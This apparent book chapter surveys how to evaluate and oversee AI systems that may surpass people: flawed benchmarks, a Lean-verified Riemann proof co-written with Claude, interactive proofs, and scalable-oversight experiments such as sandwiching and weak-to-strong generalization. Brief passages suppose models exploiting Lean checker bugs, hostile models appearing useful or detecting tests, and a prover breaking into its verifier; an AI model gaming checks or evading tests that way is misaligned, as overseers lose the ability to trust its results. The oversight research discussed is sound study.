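Wang and colleagues found KataGo's blind spots by training an adversary against a fixed copy of it. A superintelligence might also have blind spots that people could exploit, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a hostile one would not let anyone look for them this way.

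### When humans write the answer key

In Go, the rules determine who has won. For many other tasks, the only answer key comes from people, so a system loses marks whenever it is right and the key is wrong.

Poor human answers can also make a system look better than it is. By 2023, the best systems outscored people on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the comparison was unfair. On one task, people had answered only 3% of the questions the systems had to answer. On another, they had earned $3.60 an hour. Some of the official answers were also wrong. For example, one passage described shower gel as a perfectly good substitute for shampoo, but the official answer was that washing your hair with it is bad.

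Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, worked out how to compare a system with people when nobody has the right answers. They start from how often people agree. Suppose two people each label items correctly with probability *p*, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right. Both are then right, and therefore agree, at least *p*² of the time. If the two people agree on 81% of the items, *p* can't be more than √0.81, or 90%.

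Next, they compare the system's labels with the majority's. They assume that, when the majority is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right label than to repeat the mistake. Its accuracy is then at least as high as its rate of agreement with the majority. If it agrees with the majority on 92% of items, it is at least 92% accurate, while the average person is at most 90% accurate.

Xu and colleagues applied this to 10,000 pairs of sentences, where the task was to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They estimated that the average person was at most 87.9% accurate and that the best system was at least 91.9% accurate. After allowing for chance, they were more than 99.9% confident that the system was better. For judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, they were only 62% confident that the best system was better than the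 average person.

These figures are reliable only if the assumption about mistakes holds. That is doubtful for a system that learned from human labels, because it may have learned people's mistakes too. Xu and colleagues could check the assumption only on pictures of coloured shapes, where they knew the right answers. They recommend collecting some reliable answers for each new task. They use "superhuman" to mean better than the average annotator, a much lower standard than being better than the best humans.

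### An exam with no top mark

A test with a maximum score can't show how far a system is above that maximum. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) therefore uses mathematical problems that may always have a better answer. One is to build a network with as many points as possible, where no point has more than four connections and every point can be reached from any other in at most five steps.

Finding a large network is hard, but a computer can easily check that a network follows the rules and count its points, even if nobody knows the largest possible size. The score is the number of points divided by 364, the size of the largest published network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built a network with 203 points without using any tools, and so scored about 0.56. A network with 400 points would score 1.10.

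The exam has 69 problems of 14 types. Zhang compares the answers to 30 problems with the best published results, and the answers to the other 39 with results from his own algorithms. Some answers are too large to write out, so models can submit a certificate, a compact description that a computer can check. A model's overall score is 100 if its answers match the reference results on average.

Without tools, the models scored between 7.6 and 91.9, and GPT-6 Astra did best. With two hours per problem, web access and a computer that could run code, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 180, Astra 143 and GPT-5.6 Luna 119.

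None of the three models beat a published record, so Opus's score of 180 does not show that it is far better than human mathematicians. Astra matched 29 of the 30 records, and the other two models matched 23 each. The models gained their points above 100 on the other 39 problems, where the references may be weaker than what mathematicians have published. On one of these problems, Astra's answer was nine times as large as the reference, which contributed 13 of Astra's 143 points. Matching a record is weak evidence of mathematical ability if a model can look it up on the web. Beating one would be much stronger evidence, because there would be no published answer to copy.

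Even for published records, the size of an improvement doesn't show how difficult it was. One problem is to find how many whole numbers, starting from 1, can be coloured with eight colours so that no two numbers have the same colour as their sum. Work published in 2000 gave a record of 5,041, which mathematicians raised to 5,286 in 2021 and 5,362 in 2026. On Zhang's scale, those 26 years of progress are an increase from 1 to 1.06.

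The failure to beat any record applies only to these models under these conditions. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which were built to make discoveries, have already improved on published constructions.

### Intelligence as compression

Zhang measures mathematical performance without claiming that it is the same as intelligence. Hector Zenil of King's College London starts from a definition instead. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he described a superintelligence as a system flawless at finding the key features of data and at predicting whatever is predictable. This is stricter than Bostrom's definition, which allows a superintelligence to make mistakes. Zenil regards science as a form of compression. Astronomers, for example, replaced long lists of planets' positions with short laws that anyone can use to calculate those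 positions.

Mathematicians define the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will print it. No procedure can calculate this complexity for every sequence, so researchers have to approximate it.

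Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim, Zenil and colleagues published a test based on this idea, *SuperARC*, in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. They gave language models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that would produce each one. A correct formula could earn up to 1 point, depending on how well it compressed the sequence. A formula that only listed the positions of the ones could earn at most 0.1, and one that copied the sequence at most 0.01.

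The best language model, ChatGPT-4.5, averaged 0.042. Several newer models, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored zero. The researchers' own method of approximating complexity scored a perfect 1, which they say is by design. They conclude that language models are far from superintelligence and that newer versions are often worse than older ones.

The zeros probably understate the models' ability. A model that copied every sequence would have scored about 0.008, and a model that can write long programs can surely copy a short string. The newer models may have tried to find a real formula and failed, or misunderstood the task. The scoring also penalises copying even when copying is the best answer, as it is for a random sequence.

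Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues based their ranking on binary sequences alone. The models did better on sequences of other whole numbers, but the researchers left these out because they thought the models were remembering formulas from their training data. This precaution is reasonable, but it excludes the questions on which the models did best.

A perfect score also requires very little of what people usually mean by intelligence, since the method that achieved it can't drive a car or hold a conversation. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that a system could excel at their test without common sense or social intelligence.

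Both tests measure what their designers decided to measure. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that AI researchers should demand this too, and should especially check whether a score predicts how a system will perform elsewhere. He points out that a written intelligence test might measure people's intelligence well but could not measure a dog's, because dogs can't read.

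Researchers could check the Endless Exam by seeing whether the models that do best on it also solve more open problems of other types. Zenil told Nautilus that his team wanted to test the kind of intelligence useful in science. To check his test, researchers could give new scientific problems to an older model that scored relatively high on it and a newer model that scored zero. If the newer model solved far more of the problems, that would be evidence that the test measures something else.

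## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis: checking what nobody yet understands

None of the models that took the Endless Exam beat a published record, but in November 2026 an unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November in a four-page note. He published the full argument as 17,374,215 lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he and Claude began in earnest on 6 October and finished on 16 November. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied several key steps. Some of these steps belong to an area of number theory that Alpöge said he had not mastered, and Hindustan Times (2026) quotes his warning that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

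One day later, people who work on Lean and on Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Their reasons, given in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), did not require anyone to understand the argument.

### The hypothesis

The zeta function turns one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) into another. The numbers it turns into zero, called its zeros, determine how accurately a simple formula can predict how many primes there are up to a given number. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these zeros have real part ½, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

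There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate is too high by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count.

The hypothesis was always falsifiable, since a single zero in the wrong place would refute it. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros and found none in the wrong place. But no number of examples can prove a statement about infinitely many zeros, and examples have misled people about primes before. The formula's estimate of how many primes lie below a number is too high for every number anyone has tried, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low.

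### How Lean checks a proof

In a formal proof, every step applies a stated rule or definition. For example, Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number, and defines addition by two rules: adding 0 changes nothing, and adding the number after *n* gives the number after the result of adding *n*. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, we start with 2 + 0, which is 2. Then 2 + 1 is the number after 2 + 0, so it is 3, and 2 + 2 is the number after 2 + 1, so it is 4. A computer can check each step using only these rules and definitions. The steps in Alpöge's proof are of the same kind, but written out in full they take up 61.6 gigabytes.

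Nobody writes proofs in that form. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes the two layers in Lean that make it unnecessary. A large program takes the shorthand that people or AI models write and translates it into elementary steps, and a small program, the kernel, checks those steps. If the large program makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so only the kernel has to be free of errors.

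Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? He published them on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so he could not have tailored them to this proof.

### The right theorem

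Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. Suppose someone defined the "zeta function" as a function that always equals 1. It would have no zeros, so "every zero has real part ½" would be true, and Lean's kernel would accept a proof only a few lines long.

Alpöge proved a statement that others had written. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported adding it to Mathlib more than a year earlier. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention.) Loeffler and Stoll also used their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem about primes, and that proof would probably have failed if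 the definitions had been badly wrong.

This check still relies on people to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, but these are short, and experts had read them before anyone had a proof to defend. Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed the statement, but the Lean and Mathlib communities had confirmed it on 21 November.

### Gaps and hidden assumptions

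Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began testing the code within hours. He recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without an error. Dozens of other people also compiled them and got an identical file of the full proof. That rules out missing files and steps that Lean can't verify.

A proof that compiles may still be unfinished, though, because Lean lets a programmer write "sorry" in place of a step and fill it in later. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Lean then accepts every result that depends on the missing step. A programmer can also declare a new axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in two lines by declaring it as an axiom and citing it. Rute (2025), an experienced Lean user, wrote that every added axiom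 makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

Sutherland therefore had Lean list all the axioms that the proof depends on. There were three, and ordinary mathematics in Mathlib uses the same ones:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- One can choose an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- One can treat objects as equal after deciding to ignore the differences between them, as a clock treats 13 hours and 1 hour as the same.

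A "sorry" would have appeared in the list, because Lean records it as an axiom. Anyone who rejects one of the three axioms has reason to doubt not only the proof but also much of modern mathematics.

A proof of "RiemannHypothesis" could also prove something else, if somebody had changed what that name refers to. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement, with Mathlib as its only source. Two independently written programs confirmed that the statement matched Alpöge's theorem. Sutherland also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files he used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

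### Errors in the checker

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits had shown that a bug could make Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland compiled with, mark a bogus proof as checked (*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*). Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. Some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not yet seen a model do this without being asked.

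The usual precaution is to export the proof and give it to checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Lean files can run code on the computer that compiles them, so the certifiers worked from an export that contains only the proof and cannot run anything. Sutherland recorded these results on the first day:

| Checker | Result by the evening of 20 November |
|---|---|
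| Lean's own kernel, file by file | accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | accepted the full proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche, newest version | accepted the full proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | gave no verdict, because they did not support one type of definition in the proof |

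If each of three checkers independently had a 1% chance of missing a particular error, all three would miss it one time in a million. The checkers are not fully independent, because they implement the same logic, and a flaw in that logic could cause all three to miss the same error.

Breitner built con-leche to deal with this problem. It comes with a formal proof that, given the usual axioms of set theory, it can never accept a proof of a false statement. By 21 November con-ron, which has a similar guarantee, had accepted Alpöge's proof as well. One still has to trust set theory, the proof about con-leche, and the computer that runs it. According to Xataka, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero".

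Human referees have found large proofs much harder to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof, done partly by computer, that nobody can stack spheres more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. After four years, twelve referees said they were 99% sure it was right. Hales then started a project to formalise the proof, which took until August 2014.

### Where things stand

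Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Menow.fr reported that some of Sutherland's longer rechecks, which test again what other checkers had already accepted, were still running on 22 November. One of the extra theorems in Alpöge's code extends the result to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Headlines about the "generalised" Riemann hypothesis refer to this family, not to every function for which mathematicians have conjectured something similar.

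The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. According to unwire.hk, its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December the institute had not decided what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", a remark which Forshaw (2026) repeats in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

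Forshaw and other journalists put the proof's length at 250,000 pages. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge has apologised for a joke about that figure. He has promised a readable account but has published only the four-page note and the code.

Other recent results have been checked less thoroughly. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to another of Clay's problems, on whether the Navier–Stokes equations for flowing fluids can break down. OpenAI wrote its result out in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). But UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reported in December that people had not yet verified it with the same confidence. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many included Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results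 without one could contain errors. Mathematicians who want to build on a result without a Lean proof would first have to check it by hand.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

The number 8051 is the product of two primes. You could find them by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until you reached 83, the twenty-third prime. To check the answer, you only have to multiply 83 by 97. The two factors are a certificate, extra information that makes an answer easy to check even if it was hard to find.

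The difference grows with the size of the number. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number, a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Any laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second.

The certificate doesn't show how anyone found it. A clever person might notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and therefore (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Someone who sees only "83 × 97" can't tell whether its author used this trick, tried every prime or guessed, but can check the answer without knowing. A formal proof is a certificate in the same sense. Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks to find theirs, and con-leche checked it in about three minutes.

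Most computer scientists believe that some certificates are inherently much harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it. This question is the P versus NP problem, which is also on Clay's list.

### Checking by asking questions

Some facts have no known short certificate, but a more capable party can still prove them to a less capable one by answering questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such "interactive proofs" in 1985.

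Two networks of dots joined by lines are isomorphic, or the same apart from labels, if you can rename the dots of one to get the other. You can prove that two networks are the same by listing the new names. Proving that they are different means ruling out every renaming, and for 20 dots there are more than two billion billion. Nobody knows a type of short proof that works for every pair of different networks.

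In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way around this. A powerful prover claims that networks A and B are different, and a verifier with an ordinary computer tests the claim:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B, shuffles the names of its dots and shows the result to the prover.
2. The prover has to say which network it came from.

If the networks are different, the prover can work out the answer every time. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of A looks just like a shuffled copy of B, so a cheating prover can only guess, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right each round. The chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576.

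This is about as severe as a test can be, in Mayo's sense, because a false claim would almost certainly fail it. It also works however intelligent the prover is, since intelligence doesn't help anyone guess a fair coin toss. But the result of the toss has to stay secret. A prover that broke into the verifier's computer and saw it would pass every round even if its claim were false.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved a theorem known as IP = PSPACE, which extends the method far beyond networks. IP contains the problems for which a prover of unlimited ability can convince a verifier who has limited time and can toss coins. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game on a very large board, with a reasonable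 limit on the number of moves. A computer could try every line of play in a modest amount of memory, but it might take longer than the age of the universe. Shamir showed that the two classes are the same. A superhuman player could therefore prove to us that a position is winning, even though we could never search through the game ourselves. The theorem also sets a limit on the method, because no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof of this kind.

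To make this work, the verifier turns the question into a claim about an enormous sum built from polynomials (expressions such as *x*² + 3*x*). The prover states the total, and the verifier asks a series of questions at random values, each reducing the claim to a smaller one. Unless it gets lucky, a prover who starts with a false total has to keep making false claims to support it, until the last claim is small enough for the verifier to calculate. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 values, so if the verifier picks one of a trillion values at random, a false polynomial has at most a one in ten billion chance of passing that step.

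The theorem applies only to questions that someone can state in exact mathematical terms, such as whether White can force a win. For questions like whether a tax reform is wise, researchers have proposed debate between AI systems as a less rigorous counterpart.

### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives them reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, any mathematician can go through a proof alone, but this requires an argument that mathematicians can understand and share with each other. De Toffoli and Duede therefore propose to reserve the word "proof" for something intelligible and shareable that gives people insight, and Alpöge's code does not yet meet that standard.

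Alpöge's code is more open to independent checking than De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. Anyone with a large computer can download the export and check it in minutes, without having to trust him or Claude, whereas only a handful of specialists could check a difficult conventional proof, and everyone else would have to believe them. Users of con-leche do rely on software they probably haven't examined, but that software has a much better record than human referees. De Toffoli and Duede themselves point out that the proofs mathematicians publish are often incomplete and contain small mistakes.

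A second proof, announced the same day, shows a drawback of their definition. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on a different approach for almost 12 years without AI. His draft is about 900 pages long, according to Understanding AI, and he says it isn't ready to submit. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, finds it credible and sees no major gaps. People can read and discuss Masullo's argument, but so far only Alpöge's, which they can't yet explain, is known to be right. Someone who only wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true would do better to rely on Alpöge's.

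That knowledge is already useful. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, and proved that it never fails if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians can drop that condition without understanding the new proof, and they have proved many other results with a similar condition.

Almost every number theorist already believed the hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of Oxford told The New York Times, according to Hindustan Times. Mathematicians had hoped a proof would contain ideas they could use on other problems. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, writing that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things" and that work on the hypothesis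 could now begin.

Calegari's distinction is more useful than a new definition of "proof". De Toffoli and Duede could accept everything the certifiers found, and the certifiers could accept that the explanation is missing. The remaining dispute is partly about the word "proof" and partly about what mathematicians should reward. If they give unexplained code as much credit as a readable argument, fewer people may write readable arguments.

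### Could people always catch up?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. His argument starts from Turing's result that one machine, or one person with enough time and paper, can carry out any computation. He concludes that a more advanced mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by using computers.

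One objection is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Given many lifetimes, a clerk could apply the kernel's rules to Alpöge's proof by hand and confirm that every step was valid. Like con-leche, the clerk could do this without understanding the Riemann hypothesis. Deutsch would agree that following rules isn't enough, since he thinks people understand things by inventing explanations and criticising them. But Turing's result is about following rules, so it doesn't by itself show that people can invent or grasp every explanation.

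A second objection is that people may not live long enough to learn everything they could understand in principle. If an explanation took a thousand years to learn, a superintelligence could use it but no person could, even if Deutsch were right. Some theorems have very long proofs. For any limit on proof length that a computer can calculate from the length of a statement, some theorem's shortest proof exceeds that limit. Otherwise a computer could decide whether any statement was a theorem by checking every proof up to the limit, which would solve the halting problem.

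Deutsch could reply that a vast proof with no pattern explains nothing to anyone, so a superintelligence wouldn't understand the theorem either. This reply is reasonable but makes his claim hard to test. If mathematicians never understood a machine's proof, he could say that they needed more time or that there was nothing to understand.

People can test a more modest claim, that mathematicians will come to understand this proof. The precedents are encouraging. In August two of Anthropic's mathematicians worked through an earlier, partial result of Claude's about the Riemann hypothesis and related it to existing research. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that researchers who analyzed that proof found many familiar ideas. But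 at first glance he thought the proof of the full hypothesis was completely different. Alpöge expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof. Rubinstein has already circulated a draft that explains some of the methods. If number theorists use the proof's ideas to solve other problems without Claude's help, that will be good evidence that they have understood it.

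### Claims without a certificate

The certifiers did not need to know Claude's motives, because the checkers would have rejected a false proof even if Claude had been trying to deceive them. The verdict is not evidence that Claude is honest, since a hostile model trying to appear useful would also have had reason to supply a valid proof. The proof is much better evidence of ability. According to Understanding AI, Yudkowsky said that people had named this result in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

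Buzzard's first question, whether the statement is the right one, would already be a problem for a certificate that a model has no hostile motives. Mathlib has an agreed definition of the zeta function, but nobody has an agreed formal definition of a hostile motive. One could instead prove something narrower about the model's weights, such as that the model never produces a certain sentence in response to any prompt below a certain length, but a model could meet that condition and still be hostile.

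Most claims about the world can't be proved from axioms. Neither a chemist nor a computer can derive a drug's side effects that way. But if an AI recommends a drug for reasons nobody can follow, doctors can still give it to half the patients in a trial and compare the two groups. The trial takes years and leaves some chance of error, but it avoids a problem with testing some AI models, which can detect that they are being tested.

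## Experiments in which a weaker judge checks a stronger system

People might ask a superhuman system many questions whose answers they couldn't check with a proof or by observing a result soon enough, as they can in a drug trial. Researchers don't have such a system to test how well people could judge its answers, so they run stand-in experiments. A weak judge, usually a non-expert or a small AI model, checks a stronger system on questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

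The result holds for that judge and that system, but it may not hold for a superhuman system, just as Burden's written intelligence test for people doesn't work for dogs. Philosophers of physics have examined this kind of inference from one system to another in a case where the same equation at least describes both the stand-in and the target.

### Sound waves in place of light

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that light can't escape. In a calculation published in 1975, Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes still give off faint radiation. Nobody has detected it. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would be about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, and its radiation would be drowned out by the microwaves that fill space, which are at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

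In 1981 the physicist William Unruh suggested studying a fluid instead. In a bathtub with a loudspeaker below the drain, no sound would escape if the water rushed down faster than sound could travel up through it. Physicists call this a "dumb hole", in the sense of mute. If the flow has the right shape, sound waves in the fluid obey an equation of the same form as the one for waves near a black hole, so by Hawking's calculation the dumb hole should give off a faint sound.

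In ordinary water, heat would hide this sound, so experimenters have used other waves and other fluids. One group sent surface waves against the current in a tank with an obstacle on the bottom. Halving the depth of the water doubles the speed of the current and slows the waves by about 30%, so at some point the waves can't get any further. The waves that came back had the pattern Hawking's calculation predicts. But the experimenters had made the original waves, whereas a black hole would have to radiate on its own.

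In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported spontaneous radiation in a gas so cold that its atoms behaved like a single quantum object. He measured correlations between sound on the two sides of the boundary, which nobody could do with a real black hole. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) also lists a later experiment of this kind by de Nova and colleagues.

These experiments are relevant to a known weakness in Hawking's calculation. The calculation traces the radiation back to the edge of the black hole, where its wavelengths are so short that physicists expect the theory to fail. The theory of the fluid similarly fails at distances as small as those between atoms, because it treats the fluid as continuous. If the sound still appears, the effect can survive at least one such failure.

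### Can a fluid confirm something about a black hole?

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017) argue in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* that an experiment on a fluid can support a claim about a black hole, under strict conditions. One model must describe the fluid well, another must describe the black hole well, and the two must have the same mathematical form. If experimenters then see the predicted effect in the fluid, they have reason to expect it in the black hole.

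Dardashti and colleagues accept that matching equations are not enough. They also require support from outside the two models, such as an explanation of the match that has been tested elsewhere. For example, gravity and the electric force both weaken with the square of the distance. Physicists explain that a force behaves this way in three-dimensional space if the particles that carry it have no mass. The weak nuclear force has heavy carriers and follows a different law. For Hawking radiation, Dardashti and colleagues suggest theoretical arguments that the effect doesn't depend on what the medium is made of, backed by experiments in several very different media. They did not claim that anyone had met these conditions yet.

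Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018) reply in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* that this argument assumes what it needs to show. Hawking's radiation follows from his model, so anyone who assumes that the model describes real black holes has already assumed that they radiate. Experiments with the fluids can show that whatever fits the model will radiate, but not that black holes fit it. A pendulum and an electrical circuit also obey equations of the same form, and one can stand in for the other because people have tested both, but nobody can test a black hole in this way.

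Some invented numbers show what each side gets right. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 40% chance that black holes and fluids are alike in the relevant way, so that either both radiate or neither does. If they are not alike, she gives black holes a 10% chance of radiating. Before the experiments, she gives the fluids a 50% chance of radiating, so her probability that black holes radiate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. If experiments make her certain that the fluids radiate, it rises to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46%.

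So the experiments do provide some evidence, as Dardashti and colleagues say. But a hundred more would leave her at 46% unless they also gave her a reason to raise the 40%, and Crowther and colleagues deny that experiments on fluids can do that. Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg also found a limit in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), a more detailed Bayesian analysis they wrote with Stephan Hartmann. They concluded that even an extraordinarily wide range of experiments would not settle the matter.

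Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What’s so special about black hole simulations?*, think that Crowther and colleagues ask for too much. Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains because the dark patches on it looked like the shadows of mountains on Earth. He had not confirmed that light travels in straight lines on the Moon, and he couldn't go there to check, but his observations were still evidence. Nappo and Cangiotti propose three conditions for using one system to learn about another:

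- The two systems are physically alike, in ways that experts can recognise without assuming the theory in question.
- The similarities matter for the effect that researchers want to predict.
- Nobody knows of a difference that would undermine the comparison.

Researchers who test drugs on mice rely on conditions like these, since mice and people share much of their biology. The conditions are also more useful for AI than the argument from matching equations, because no equation describes both a small model supervising a large one and a person supervising a superintelligence. AI researchers have to argue from similarities, such as a shared training method, and look for differences that would invalidate the comparison.

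### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed one such experiment in 2021. Researchers choose a task that experts do well but that non-experts and the AI model do badly on their own. The model must also have useful knowledge that the non-experts lack. The non-experts then try to get good answers out of the model by questioning or training it, and the experts grade the result. The design is called "sandwiching" because the model sits between the non-experts and the experts.

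The experts must take no part in the experiment until the grading, because if the model learned from even a few of their answers, the non-experts would have help that nobody could give them with a superhuman system. Their grading can then show how often wrong answers looked right to the non-experts, which is normally hidden. If the non-experts approved 90% of the model's answers and the experts find only 70% of all the answers correct, at least 20% of the answers looked right but were wrong.

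Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simple version of this kind of experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exams in dozens of academic and professional subjects, and from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long passages that they had too little time to read properly. They could chat with a language model that was often wrong. People using the model did substantially better than the model alone and better than people alone.

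Participants who copied the model's answers would have matched its score, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers despite lacking the expertise to answer the questions on their own. This result is encouraging, and the judges were people, whereas many later experiments used small models as judges. But the model, though unreliable, was not deceptive. Bowman and colleagues call chatting with a model a trivial baseline and present the experiment as a proof of concept.

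A sandwiching experiment also works only while some experts are clearly better than the model. By 2024 the best models scored about 90% on MMLU, roughly the estimated score of human specialists, so its exams no longer met this condition. Researchers can move to harder questions, but when a model overtakes the best experts on a task, nobody is left to grade the result. The design therefore stops working just before models surpass the best experts, which is the case it is meant to inform us about.

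Some questions have no agreed expert even now. If doctors disagree about when to withdraw life support, an experiment can show that a model's answers match those of the doctors the experimenters chose, but not that the answers are right.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

In December 2023 Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human non-experts with a small AI model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* asks what happens when a weak supervisor trains a student that is more capable than itself:

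1. Train a small model on correct answers, and measure its accuracy.
2. Let the small model label new questions, mistakes included.
3. Train a large model on those labels, and measure its accuracy.
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The fourth step gives the ceiling. Burns and colleagues then calculated the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance from the weak supervisor to the ceiling that the student covers:

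performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75, of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. The result would be 0 if the student only imitated its supervisor, and 1 if it did as well as a student trained on correct answers. The measure depends heavily on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 95, the same student would have recovered only 15/35, or 0.43.

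The student can outdo its teacher because it is a large model that has already learned a great deal from reading text, and the teacher's labels mainly indicate which task it should do. Suppose the teacher marks emails as spam or not spam and gets one in ten wrong at random. The student can't learn a rule that reproduces random mistakes, so it learns the rule behind the correct labels. If the teacher instead marks every email from a bank as spam, the student can learn that mistake because it follows a rule.

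On 22 language tasks, large students usually did better than their supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than half the gap. Burns and colleagues got better results by also rewarding the student for keeping its own confident answers when they disagreed with the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% of the gap. A model about as capable as GPT-2 could thus train GPT-4 to perform close to the level of GPT-3.5.

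The students did worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This failure matters because developers use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of the gap for a given supervisor, the opposite of the trend on the language tasks. Extrapolating from the language tasks would therefore have overestimated recovery for larger gaps in chess.

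Burns and colleagues pointed out two differences between their set-up and one in which people supervise a model more capable than themselves. A large model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may imitate a person's mistakes more easily than a small model's. The language tasks also tested knowledge that people had already written down, so the student may have needed only a hint to use it, whereas written answers are unlikely to exist for questions that no human can answer.

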